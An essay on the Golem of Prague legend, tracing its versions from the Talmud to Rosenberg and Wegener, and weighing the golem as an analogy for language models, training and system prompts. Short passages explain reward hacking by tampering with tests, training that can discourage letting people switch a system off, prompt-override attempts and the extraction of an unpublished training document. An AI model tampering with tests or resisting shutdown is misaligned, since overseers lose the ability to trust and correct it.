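# The Golem of Prague as an analogy for artificial intelligence

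## The legend and its versions

In Jewish tradition, a golem is a human figure made of earth and brought to life by Hebrew letters or divine names. In the most famous legend, Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel (died 1609), a Talmudist and philosopher better known as the Maharal, creates a golem in Prague. Writers have used the story to discuss computers since the 1960s. Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, put a golem in the title of a 1964 book, and in 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, compared the golem of Prague with a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Writers now also compare the golem with artificial intelligence (AI), particularly systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step.

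The golem's maker, its purpose, how it is stopped and how it goes wrong all vary between versions of the legend, so anyone who compares it to artificial intelligence has to choose a version. Most of what people remember about the golem of Prague is less than two hundred years old.

### The familiar story

In the version most people know, the Jews of Prague live under threat in the late sixteenth century, during the reign of Emperor Rudolf II. Christians accuse them of killing children to use their blood in ritual, a false charge known as the blood libel. The Maharal goes down to the river Vltava, shapes a man out of clay and brings it to life with Hebrew incantations. He puts the shem, a slip bearing a name of God, in its mouth or, in some tellings, writes *emet*, Hebrew for "truth", on its forehead. The golem cannot speak. It fetches water and chops wood for the rabbi's household, or it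 guards the ghetto against people who plot to harm it. Each Friday before sunset the rabbi takes out the shem so that the golem will rest on the Sabbath. One Friday he forgets, or in some tellings the golem grows too violent, and it rages until he pulls out the slip or rubs out the first letter of *emet*, leaving *met*, "dead". According to the legend, its clay still lies in the attic of the Old-New Synagogue.

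The alternatives in that summary come from different versions of the legend, told in different centuries and, in some cases, in a different town. Recent accounts combine them too. *The Golem of Prague*, a telling in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, has the golem brought to life by an inscription or a parchment, after which the guardian slips out of the rabbi's control. *Brave New Golems*, a Jewish Review of Books essay on golems in popular fiction, also gives two ways of starting the golem, and says it is stopped either because it has done its job or because it has got out of control.

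### Rava's man and the medieval rituals

The oldest story, in the Babylonian Talmud (tractate Sanhedrin, 65b), is twenty-three words of Aramaic, by the count in *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, a New Atlantis essay on the legend's use in bioethics. The sage Rava creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, concludes that one of the sages must have made him, and tells him to return to his dust. Rava gives no reason for making the man, nor Zeira for unmaking him, and the man does no work that could go wrong.

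The word "golem" does not occur in the passage. It occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139, where it refers to the unformed substance of a human being that God sees. Elsewhere, the Talmud uses it for Adam when he was still a shapeless mass of dust. According to *The Golem* (Gelbin, 2021), a history of the figure from the Enlightenment onward, Jewish mystics in medieval German-speaking lands began to use the word for a silent man of clay brought to life by an incantation.

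Their handbook was *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Creation", a short and very obscure ancient work. Schäfer explains in *Golem Variations* that, according to the book, God built the world out of ten numbers and the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet, and a person who knows how to combine them can imitate God as far as he is able. The earliest known written instructions for making a golem come from Eleazar of Worms, who lived in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries.

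Scholem held that the ritual for making these golems was an exercise in contemplation, in which the mystic shaped the figure and entered an ecstatic awareness of God's creative power. The golem, he wrote in a line quoted by the Jewish Review of Books, "no sooner created, is dissolved again into dust". In a 1990 book, the scholar Moshe Idel collected dozens of such texts, which disagree about how to make a golem and what it can do. The New Atlantis points out that they are a very small part of medieval Jewish writing. So for roughly the first thousand years of the tradition, golems did not fetch water or otherwise serve a master, and nobody lost control of one.

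### The servant of Chelm

The plot dates from the seventeenth century. Christoph Arnold, a German Christian poet, described in a letter what he had heard about the Jews of Poland, and the scholar Johann Christoph Wagenseil printed the letter in 1674. According to Arnold, they make clay men to do the housework. The word *emet* keeps the figure alive. It is very small at first but grows a little every day until it is stronger than its makers. They become frightened and remove the word's first letter, aleph, and the figure turns back into clay.

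One Rabbi Elias waited too long to do this, and his golem grew so tall that he could no longer reach the word. He ordered it to take off its boots so that it would have to bend down. When it did, he removed the letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him. Scholars identify this Elias with Elijah Baal Shem, rabbi of Chelm in Poland, who died in 1583.

Gelbin calls Arnold's letter the template for today's golem story, and she warns against assuming that it grew out of an old Yiddish folk tradition, since Christian authors wrote down so much of the early material. Some Jewish accounts do survive. A Polish kabbalist, writing around 1730 to 1750, had heard from several respectable people that Elijah made a creature that did hard work for him over a long period. It wore the word *emet* around its neck until Elijah removed it "for a certain reason" and the creature turned to dust. In this account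 it neither grows nor hurts anyone. Jacob Emden, a prominent rabbi and a descendant of Elijah, wrote in 1748 what his father had told him. In his account the golem grows, Elijah fears that it will destroy the world, and it scratches his face when he pulls the divine name from its forehead. Elijah survives in this family version, but nobody can now tell whether the family softened the ending or Arnold's informants had made it harsher.

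Jakob Grimm, the elder of the brothers who collected fairy tales, retold the story in a Romantic journal in 1808. He dropped the rabbi's name and added household rules. In his version, the golem cannot speak but understands fairly well what people tell it, and it may never leave the house alone. The figure reached German fiction through Grimm, often in a form hostile to Jews.

### No golem in the Maharal's Prague

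In all of these versions the rabbi is Polish and his golem is a domestic servant. Nothing in the Maharal's many writings suggests that he ever made a golem. The historian Shnayer Leiman (2010), in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, searched for contemporaries, Jewish or Christian, who knew of one and found none. The Maharal's pupil David Gans praised him in a chronicle of 1592 and recorded his audience with Rudolf II, but did not mention a golem. Nor is one mentioned in the lengthy praise on his tombstone or in the first sustained biography, by the Prague scholar Meir Perels, which came out in 1745.

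The silence of early sources counts against the legend because there are good reasons to expect that someone would have mentioned the golem. In 1615 Zalman Zvi Aufhausen, a Jew in Germany, answered a convert's charge that Jews made golems by magic. He replied that Jews had lost the ability after the time of the Talmud, and joked that the golems of his own country came from their mothers' wombs. Scholars in Prague had encouraged him to write. This would have been an odd reply to print six years after Rabbi Judah Loew's death if Loew's golem had walked around the city, although, as Leiman concedes, Aufhausen was writing a defence and had every motive to deny the charge.

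Yedidiah Tiah Weil is the better witness because he had the opposite motive. He was a Talmudist who was born in Prague and lived there for many years, and in a sermon of 1780 he wanted to prove that golems had existed close to his own day. He named the golems of Avigdor Kara of Prague (died 1439) and Elijah of Chelm, but not one made by the Maharal. Four years later another rabbi, Saul Berlin, mentioned a miracle in which the Maharal brought Prague Castle down from heaven to entertain the emperor. When Berlin then needed an example of a golem, he credited it to a Rabbi Naftoli.

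From these gaps Leiman infers that someone first linked the Maharal to the golem between 1780 and 1835, almost certainly in Prague, though possibly in Posen. He suggests that the story moved to the Maharal from Avigdor Kara, because stories tend to get attached to famous people. By the late eighteenth century few people remembered Kara, while printers were publishing the Maharal's works for the first time in almost 250 years. The castle tale had already been transferred to the Maharal in the same way, since its hero was a different wonder-worker when it first appeared in print in the seventeenth century.

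### German books of the 1830s and 1840s

The golem of Prague first appears in print in German. When the literary scholars Edan Dekel and David Gantt Gurley began working on the legend's origins about twenty-five years ago, nobody had identified the earliest source, Gurley recalls in the University of Oregon's *A folklore legend about power and its limits*. Their first article, *How the Golem Came to Prague* (2013), followed the legend's emergence through the first half of the nineteenth century. Their latest, *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose* (2025), traces it to an 1834 picaresque novel by Seligmann Kohn, apparently the same book that other references list as *Der jüdische Gil Blas* by Friedrich Korn. Two more of the best-known Maharal legends also go back to that novel: one in which he tricks a ghost into revealing the cause of a children's plague, and one about his last contest with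 Death.

Other versions soon followed. Ludwig August Frankl, a Bohemian-born poet, published one in an Austrian historical journal in 1836. As given in the Posen Library's *Ancestral Tales and Legends*, it opens with a trunk-like lump of clay, known as Golem, that lies under the roof of the Old-New Synagogue and that workmen leave alone for fear of bad luck. The novelist Berthold Auerbach included the story in his *Spinoza* in 1837 and linked it to the custom of reciting the psalm for the Sabbath twice in the Friday evening service. Gustav Philippson turned it into a poem in 1841. Abraham Tendlau included it in a book of legends in 1842, and a few years later Leopold Weisel, a Bohemian physician, wrote a version for a Prague collection called *Sippurim*. In Weisel's version, the golem does not harm the Maharal. The Maharal is a skilled mechanic and the golem is an automaton, which Gelbin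 reads as Enlightenment optimism about technology.

Kohn may have invented the connection or written down a story people were already telling. Leiman (2004), in *The Adventure of the Maharal of Prague in London*, favours an oral tradition going back at least to the second half of the eighteenth century, partly because Tendlau said in 1842 that he knew the tale only by word of mouth. This is weak evidence, because the story had been in print for eight years by then, long enough for people to read it and pass it on. Ezekiel Landau, a Prague rabbi who died in 1793, reportedly wanted to climb to the attic and see the remains, but nobody wrote this down until the middle of the nineteenth century. An oral tradition may well have existed before the novel, but all the evidence for it is later.

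Builders renovated the synagogue's attic in 1883 and a film crew visited it in 1984, but neither found a golem. There were also reports of golem remains in old synagogues in Posen and Vilna.

### Rosenberg's manuscript

In 1909 Yudl Rosenberg, a Polish rabbi who later moved to Canada, published *The Wondrous Deeds of the Maharal*. He presented it as an eyewitness account by the Maharal's son-in-law, Isaac Katz, from a manuscript in the Royal Library of Metz. In the book the Maharal arrives in Prague in 1572, debates the blood libel for thirty days with a Cardinal Johann Sylvester, and wins over the cardinal and Emperor Rudolf. In 1580 he still decides that he needs a golem. It serves him mostly by foiling Christian criminals who plot against the Jews, until he destroys it in 1590.

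Leiman identified several historical errors and inventions in the book. It dates the Maharal's audience with Emperor Rudolf to 1573, when Maximilian II was emperor; the real meeting took place in 1592. No cardinal called Johann Sylvester served in Prague or, it seems, anywhere else. The Royal Library in Metz, the book's supposed source, did not exist. In a 1913 sequel, supposedly from the same library, the Maharal goes to London to recover the stolen jewels of the high priest's breastplate. Rosenberg took the plot and the characters' names from a story Arthur Conan Doyle had published in 1899. The sequel is set in 1590, but its thief explains that he used a small camera to make replicas of the stones.

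Leiman nonetheless defends Rosenberg against the charge of fraud. A souvenir volume for Rosenberg's seventieth birthday, in 1931, listed both books under folk literature, and Leiman concludes that Rosenberg never claimed they were history. That is hard to reconcile with the original publication, in which Rosenberg described in detail how he had acquired the manuscript, as Leiman himself points out elsewhere. Many novelists have invented manuscripts, but Rosenberg was also a working rabbi who published a Passover ritual under the Maharal's name from the same imaginary library, and his readers had no way to tell whether they were reading fiction.

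His golem is a capable assistant. According to The New Atlantis's summary, it cannot speak but communicates in other ways, works as a synagogue beadle, and passes for an ordinary man on missions outside the ghetto. It never kills anyone, and there is only "a hint" of it escaping its master. Citing "the golem of Prague" as a tale of a creature turning on its maker leaves out this version, the most influential one.

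Rosenberg did change the golem's role from servant to protector. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Golem Revival* dates this change to 1909 and says the golem did only domestic tasks before then. This is slightly oversimplified, because the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz had already published a story in 1893 in which the golem saves the Jews of Prague from a massacre. But Rosenberg's book spread the idea worldwide, with help from Chayim Bloch, who reworked it in German, published his version as a book in 1920 and presented it as old folklore. Gelbin and The New Atlantis both call Bloch's version plagiarism.

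Some Orthodox readers still accept the story as fact. In 2009 the rabbinic journal *Ha-Ma'or* printed six proofs that the Maharal made a golem, and a later issue added four. Leiman, who writes for the same readership, answers them one at a time. One proof is a phrase on the tombstone, "it is not possible to relate", which in full refers to the Maharal's many good deeds. Another is a letter dated 1583 in which the Maharal says Heaven told him to make a golem, but the letter is a twentieth-century forgery based on Rosenberg. A third is that the Maharal could not have ended the blood libel without a golem, but he did not end it. No evidence connects him with stopping a single case, and Poland alone had eighty-one recorded accusations between 1547 and 1787. The Lubavitcher Rebbe Yosef Yitzchok Schneersohn visited the attic and, by one report, saw what was left of the golem. Leiman allows that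 this testimony may be enough for the Rebbe's followers, but it is not a substitute for a sixteenth-century document.

Orthodox opinions differ widely on whether the Maharal made a golem. In 2006 a strictly Orthodox internet newsletter concluded that it was "unclear" whether he ever had. Leiman recalls in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* that he congratulated the newsletter's editors and received an apparently angry email. Solomon Judah Rapoport, a chief rabbi of Prague in the nineteenth century, denied the story outright. Rabbi Moshe Einstadter, a more recent writer, left open whether the Maharal made a golem but thought it beyond debate that he could have.

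### Film and stage

The destructive golem gained most of its fame in the years just after the First World War. The German actor and director Paul Wegener made and starred as the golem in three films, which the Jewish Museum Berlin dates to 1915, 1917 and 1920. Only the last, *The Golem: How He Came into the World*, survives. According to Gelbin, its plot largely follows Bloch's tales, and its images of the golem chopping wood, defending the ghetto and finally running amok fixed the legend for a mass audience. In the closing scene, the golem topples over when a small girl takes the amulet from its chest.

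H. Leivick's Yiddish verse play *The Golem* followed in 1921. In the opening scene, which appears in the Posen Library, the seventy-year-old Maharal kneads clay on a deserted riverbank at daybreak. Leivick's golem can speak, and it turns violent against the people it was meant to protect. According to *The New Atlantis*, the motif of the golem that breaks loose comes from Grimm, Wegener and Leivick, and discussions of science and technology mostly draw on these later versions.

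### The versions compared

| Version | Maker | Purpose | What animates it | Does it speak? | What goes wrong | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talmud, Sanhedrin 65b | Rava | Not stated | Not stated | No | Nothing | Rabbi Zeira sends it back to dust |
| Medieval rituals | Jewish mystics | Contemplation, on Scholem's reading | Letter combinations and divine names | No | Nothing | It dissolves as soon as it exists |
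| Arnold, printed 1674 | Elijah of Chelm | Housework | *Emet* | No | It grows every day | The rabbi removes the aleph and the clay crushes him |
| Emden, 1748 | Elijah of Chelm | Not stated | A divine name on the forehead | Not stated | It grows, and Elijah fears for the world | He removes the name and gets a scratched face |
| Grimm, 1808 | Unnamed Polish Jews | Housework | A spoken divine name, with *emet* on the forehead | No, but it understands | It grows every day | As in Arnold |
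| Prague tale in its common nineteenth-century form | The Maharal | Housework | The shem | No | He forgets to remove the shem before the Sabbath | He pulls it out and the golem falls to pieces |
| Rosenberg, 1909 | The Maharal | Defence against the blood libel | Incantations over river mud | No, but it communicates | Almost nothing | The Maharal destroys it after ten years |
| Wegener, 1920 | Rabbi Löw | Defence of the ghetto | A magic word in an amulet on the chest | No | It runs amok | A child removes the amulet |

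Retellings tend to conflate four different failures, two of which appear in the Chelm and Sabbath stories. In the Chelm story, Elijah's golem stays obedient to the end, even taking off its boots when he tells it to. It is dangerous because it has grown so large and because Elijah can no longer reach the switch that turns it off. In the Sabbath story, the rabbi has a routine that stops the golem every week, and the trouble comes when he skips it one week.

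In a separate motif, the golem does exactly what it is told but not what the speaker meant. This motif has little basis in the older texts. Rosenberg's golem is literal-minded, and later storytellers drew on Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), in which an enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. Jewish writers in the 1840s proposed that Goethe had taken his idea from the golem. Gelbin thinks the poem was an obvious model for later additions to the golem story.

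Most people now associate the word "golem" with one kind of failure, a violent rampage. In Gelbin's summary, the Prague tales from the 1830s onward already had a servant that one day gets out of control. By the end of the century, according to the Jewish Review of Books, the golem had become a protector that sometimes grew so indiscriminately violent that the people it protected had to destroy it. Peretz's story of 1893 is a less clear case because its golem is killing the people who attacked the ghetto, as the rabbi intended. The Jews beg the rabbi to stop it because soon there will be no gentiles left to heat the ovens on the Sabbath. Storytellers had therefore been using the rampage for decades before Wegener and Leivick took it up.

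### Language models, agents, training and alignment

Most AI systems that people now compare with the golem are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers automatically. It runs the network on examples, scores its outputs by a chosen measure, and slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that improves the score. After a huge number of these adjustments, the network does well on the measure. Engineers choose the examples, the measure and the overall design, and they can read every parameter in the finished network, but reading them does not explain why the network produces one output rather than another.

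A language model is a neural network that developers first train on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. To continue a chemistry lesson or an argument correctly, the network needs parameters that somehow capture a good deal of chemistry and of how arguments go, as well as grammar. The developers then train it further, on examples of helpful answers and on scores for its own attempts, so that it answers questions and carries out instructions instead of just continuing a document.

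An AI agent runs such a model in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The model produces a command, ordinary software executes it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to produce the next command. The loop may run for hundreds of steps on one request, which might be no more specific than to fix a program or book a trip.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. It is hard partly because training relies on a measure that only stands in for that intention. For example, if developers train a model to write programs and score it by how many automatic tests each program passes, the model can score very well by learning to tamper with the tests. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated measure in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measure is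 a training reward. A related concept, corrigibility, is a system's disposition to let people correct it or switch it off. Training does not guarantee corrigibility, and can discourage it when only completed tasks are rewarded, because a system that is switched off completes none.

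## The animating words compared with programs and training

A golem and a computer program both start with words. This is probably the most natural part of the comparison with machines, and Scholem built his 1965 speech on it. The comparison fits the computers of his day much better than it fits a language model, which gets most of its behaviour from training.

### Making a golem out of letters

Eleazar of Worms gave instructions for making a golem in a commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah*. The maker must purify himself, put on white clothes and find one or two companions, because nobody may study the book alone. He kneads mountain soil that no one has ever ploughed with running water and shapes it into a body. Then he combines letters, one limb at a time. In the translation in Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem*, a collection of sources from an online library of Jewish texts, each limb goes with the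 letter that *Sefer Yetzirah* assigns to it. The maker works through the combinations with each of five vowels, using a letter of the four-letter name of God with every vowel.

The limbs have letters because Eleazar thought that the world, the year and the human body had the same plan. He divided the twenty-two Hebrew letters into groups of three, seven and twelve. In the body, these groups correspond to the three main sections, the seven openings of the face and twelve limbs and organs.

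The combinations are pairs, which *Sefer Yetzirah* calls gates. The rule, in the translation on Sefaria, is to join aleph with all the other letters and all the others with aleph, and so on through the alphabet. Each of the 22 letters can pair with 21 others, which makes 22 × 21 = 462, but this counts aleph-bet and bet-aleph separately. Halving it gives the traditional number:

22 × 21 / 2 = 231

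Eleazar's surviving text has 221 rather than 231. *Golem*, Krawczyk's Polish study of the legend's roots, reports both numbers. An alphabet of 22 letters has 231 pairs and one of 21 has 210, so 221 can't be a full count of pairs for any alphabet. Either a copyist made a mistake or the number counts something else. Even if each pair takes only one vowel at a time, 231 pairs and five vowels make 1,155 combinations to recite, before the divine name is added.

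According to Scholem's encyclopaedia entry, reprinted as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, the makers walked around the figure "as in a dance" while reciting letter combinations, and it came to life. To undo the work, they walked in the other direction and recited the same combinations in reverse order, and the figure sank back. In a thirteenth-century story about the prophet Jeremiah and his son, the golem itself tells them to unmake it by writing the alphabets backwards on the earth they have strewn, while concentrating on the opposite of what they wanted when they built it.

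In *Golems and God*, Idel compares the source of power in these texts with the boast of Simon Magus, a magician in early Christian literature, who claimed to have made a boy out of air by his own power. The Jewish mystics relied instead on a technique that existed outside them, in a book. In a legend that Idel dates to between the eighth and eleventh centuries, God looks into *Sefer Yetzirah* while making the world, as a builder looks at a plan.

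The tables used to animate the golem are the part of the tradition that most resembles programming, because they set out an exact written procedure whose effect depends on the symbols and their order. But the makers carry out the procedure themselves. The golem never receives the tables, which contain no instructions for what it should do once it stands up.

### Mistakes in the ritual

Scholem claimed that in the older texts the danger lay in the maker's mistakes and not in the creature, and this mostly holds up. In his essay *The Idea of the Golem*, he argued that an error in carrying out the instructions harms the maker and leaves the golem unharmed. In his encyclopaedia entry, he called the golem's own destructive power a "new motive" that first appeared in the legends about Elijah of Chelm. However, Idel points out in the introduction to his book on the golem that Scholem found the idea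 already implicit in Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century kabbalist. Scholem also thought the danger came from forces in the earth the golem was made of, rather than from the letters.

Medieval kabbalists warned directly about dangerous mistakes. The Spanish kabbalist Abraham Abulafia, who died around 1291, wrote that if a person mispronounces the letter that governs a limb, that limb of his own body will move out of place and change its form. Another thirteenth-century kabbalist required his readers to know the calculation "so as not to err" when joining letters and vowels. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin, the golem recipes also warn that even small errors have grave consequences.

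The claim leaves out that medieval authors worried about successful rituals as well as botched ones. In the story about Jeremiah, the ritual works perfectly, but the golem objects that people will now honour its makers in place of God. Jeremiah concludes that one should study these matters to understand God's power but never practise them. Idel suggests that the objection came from an Arabic book on agriculture and magic, in which a king forbids a sorcerer to make a second artificial man because it might corrupt the faith of the masses.

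### Scholem names a computer

The Weizmann Institute in Rehovot completed Israel's first computer, WEIZAC, in 1955. It filled a space the size of a large auditorium and cost about $50,000, roughly a fifth of the institute's annual budget. By 1959 it was starting to fail, and the institute finished a successor in 1963. According to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*, Scholem suggested that Chaim Pekeris, the head of the project, call the new machine Golem Aleph. Pekeris agreed, provided that Scholem explained the name at the dedication.

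On 17 June 1965, Gershom Scholem described Rabbi Loew as the spiritual ancestor of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener. He then compared the Golem of Prague point by point with a computer at Rehovot, which he also called a golem.

Scholem began with the symbols. The old golem came from combinations of the twenty-two Hebrew letters, and the new one needs only 0 and 1. He said that the old kabbalists would have been glad of the simplification. Hebrew letters can always be translated into binary. Four binary digits give 2⁴ = 16 patterns, too few for the alphabet, but five give 32, so five digits per letter are enough to write *Sefer Yetzirah* in a computer's memory.

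But the Hebrew letters resemble binary digits only in form. For Eleazar, it matters which letter goes with which limb, because God made the world with these letters and no others. On Abulafia's account, a kabbalist who swapped aleph and bet throughout would risk harm to his own limbs. Binary digits have no such powers, so an engineer could swap every 0 and 1 throughout a computer, redesign the circuits to match, and get the same result from every calculation.

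Scholem next compared the golem's source of energy, the name of God, with the computer's, electricity. This separates two functions that the ritual combines. The letters in the tables give the golem its form, and the name gives it life. A computer has a program and a power supply, and the power supply carries no instructions. The Prague story has the name but no tables of letters, so by Scholem's comparison the shem corresponds to the computer's electricity rather than its program.

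He admitted that the computer compared badly with the golem in appearance, because the golem looked like a man and the machine was not beautiful. He hoped that time would show what spiritual beauties the computer had inside.

Scholem predicted that engineers would make computers smaller, whereas the golem grew when it flew into its rage. The golem's sudden growth during the Sabbath rampage is Scholem's combination of the Prague story with the one from Chelm. He was right about the components, but developers now train the largest models on many thousands of processors at once, in buildings far bigger than the auditorium that WEIZAC filled.

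Scholem's last comparison holds up best. He doubted whether the golem of Prague could correct its mistakes, but the new one seemed able, "in some ways, to learn and to improve himself". In 1965 this was true of only a few experiments. Wiener's 1964 book had discussed a draughts program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, that got better with play. Scholem treated learning as one more improvement on the old model and congratulated the modern kabbalists on it. But his first comparison, between letters and binary code, does not explain what a machine does once it can learn.

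The speech was entertainment as well as argument. Scholem complained that the institute had never funded his proposed Institute for Experimental Demonology and Magic, and he closed by telling the golem and its creator to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". Gelbin takes the speech seriously as Scholem's way of reclaiming the golem. In a 1915 poem, Scholem had lamented the decadence that surrounded the golem in Gustav Meyrink's novel, and fifty years later he made the golem a constructive symbol of Jewish technology.

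### Writing a program and training a network

Golem Aleph ran conventional programs, which are texts that fix behaviour step by step. For example, a program might read an invoice, add its amount to the total, go on to the next one, and stop after the last. If the total is wrong, a programmer can go through the text and find the faulty line. One wrong symbol can ruin the result, which resembles the medieval warnings, although those concerned injury to the maker's limbs.

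A language model also runs on conventional programs, but these contain no lines about how to answer a question. They contain the arithmetic of the network and the procedure for training it. In the first phase of training, the procedure breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of

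−log p(correct next token, given the tokens before it)

over all the positions in the text. Suppose the text is "The rabbi took the slip out of the golem's mouth", and the network has processed everything up to the last word. If it gives "mouth" a probability of 0.02, the loss at that position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If it gives a probability of 0.05, the loss falls to about 3.0. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero.

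The training program then changes the parameters by the rule

θ ← θ − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one entry for each parameter, and each entry measures how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, keeps the step small. If a parameter is 0.80, its entry in the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, its new value is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule and apply them over trillions of tokens.

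Nobody writes a line about rabbis, slips or mouths during training, and the parameters that complete a sentence about them also serve for chemistry and cookery. This is very different from Eleazar's tables, which gave the letter for each limb, because engineers have no table that gives the parameter for each behaviour. Researchers do find parts of networks that correspond to particular concepts, but only by experiment after training.

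Later training changes what the scores measure. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on those. Other answers came from the model itself, and contractors ranked them. From the rankings, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

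1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so a lead of one point means that people should choose A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the training program adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had not had this training. For mathematics and programming, developers can use automatic checks in place of the reward model, for example by testing whether the answer is right or the code runs.

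The training run is the part of AI development that most resembles the golem ritual. Engineers write an exact procedure and apply it to raw material, producing a model whose parts they did not design individually. A mistake in the procedure or the scoring can affect the whole model. But while Abulafia warned that someone who recites wrongly gets hurt, an engineer who sets a bad reward gets a flawed model that other people then use.

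The reversal that returns the golem to dust also has a partial counterpart in training. Changing the minus sign in the update rule to a plus makes training raise the loss instead of lowering it, so the network gets worse at predicting the text it is processing. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang et al., 2022) used this method to remove models' ability to reproduce particular passages, with little damage to the larger models' general performance. The method doesn't retrace a model's training back to the untrained network. Developers keep saved copies from earlier stages for that purpose.

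### The instructions that are still in words

Developers still write instructions in ordinary language. The most direct kind is the system prompt, text that a company places before the user's messages. It might set the model's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. The model processes this text each time it answers, so a change takes effect immediately, without any training.

The system prompt is the closest thing in current AI, in form, to the slip in the golem's mouth. It is a short text that someone can insert, remove or replace. It can also have a large effect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. But removing the system prompt doesn't stop a model from working, because it still answers in the manner its training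 has given it.

A system prompt also works only because of training. A network trained solely to continue documents might respond to an instruction by writing more instructions. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to prioritize the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from users or web pages. The model became much more resistant to attempts to override its instructions, but some still succeeded. It had learned a tendency to follow this priority, with exceptions that nobody had written down.

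Longer documents set out how a company wants its models to behave in general. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the company's reasons, which Anthropic hopes the model will apply in situations no rule covers.

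These documents mostly take effect during training, whereas the shem drives the golem directly. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, including to produce and grade training examples, so that the text shapes the model's parameters. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an earlier version that Anthropic had not published. Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, confirmed that the company had trained the model on such a document. Some of the wording had ended up in the parameters, and nobody can simply remove it from them.

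Neither company claims that its document completely governs what its models do. OpenAI has acknowledged in the Model Spec that its production models do not fully reflect it, and Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect and that parts of Claude's character will probably not fit the description. Independent testing has also found gaps. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than a hundred statements from the developers' published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The judges were also language models, so some of the measured gap may come from the judging.

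Part of the trouble comes from how the models' guidelines are worded. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models situations in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as a business's interests and fairness to its customers. The models' answers diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. Where they disagreed strongly, the guidelines often contradicted themselves or left the matter open. The programming language determines the one effect of a line in a conventional program, but a model has to interpret a sentence in a constitution, and that interpretation also comes from training.

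The written documents therefore have a real but partial influence on a model. Its constitution describes only what the company was aiming for, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaves has to test it.

### Unplanned abilities and human intentions

The gap between what developers write and what they get inspired a short-lived use of the word "golem" in 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful uses of technology. In a talk that March called *The A.I. Dilemma*, they shortened "generative large language multi-modal models" to GLLMM and turned this into "Gollem-class AIs". The pun referred to abilities that appear in large models without anyone having planned them. Their examples included arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, which the models seemed unable to do until they reached a certain size and abruptly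 succeeded.

Developers did not program these abilities. A network learns arithmetic, as it does chemistry, because this helps it to continue texts. Whether the abilities appear suddenly is more doubtful. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that much of the apparent suddenness comes from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and then to 0.95, the score for whole answers rises from under 1 per cent to 11 and then to 60, so steady improvement on digits looks like a leap. This doesn't make every new ability predictable, since a user who needs the whole answer does experience a leap.

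The pun is a weak reading of the legend. Harris and Raskin described golems as inanimate objects that suddenly gain capacities of their own, but the golem of Chelm gains size and strength, never a skill its maker had not expected. Scholem's remark about forces in the earth would have supported the comparison better, because it traces the surprise to the raw material, and much of what surprises people in a language model does come from the text it trained on.

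Hospodářské noviny, a Czech business daily, has more recently used the golem to make almost the opposite point. It says the golem came to life only when a person placed the shem in its forehead, did not act by itself, and needed intention, guidance and limits. The newspaper considers this a surprisingly accurate picture of artificial intelligence. It argues that companies should stop treating AI as a toy, manage it as a real part of their work, and accept the same responsibility for it as for any other colleague.

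That is sensible management advice, but only half of it fits the story. Like an AI agent waiting for a task, the golem doesn't start itself. The other half doesn't fit because the shem bears a name of God but no guidance. The rabbi conveys his intentions by telling the golem what to do. In Weisel's version of 1847, the golem tears down houses and uproots trees with the shem still in its mouth. The only limit on it in that story is the rabbi's habit of removing the shem every Friday.

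## Obeying the words and missing the meaning

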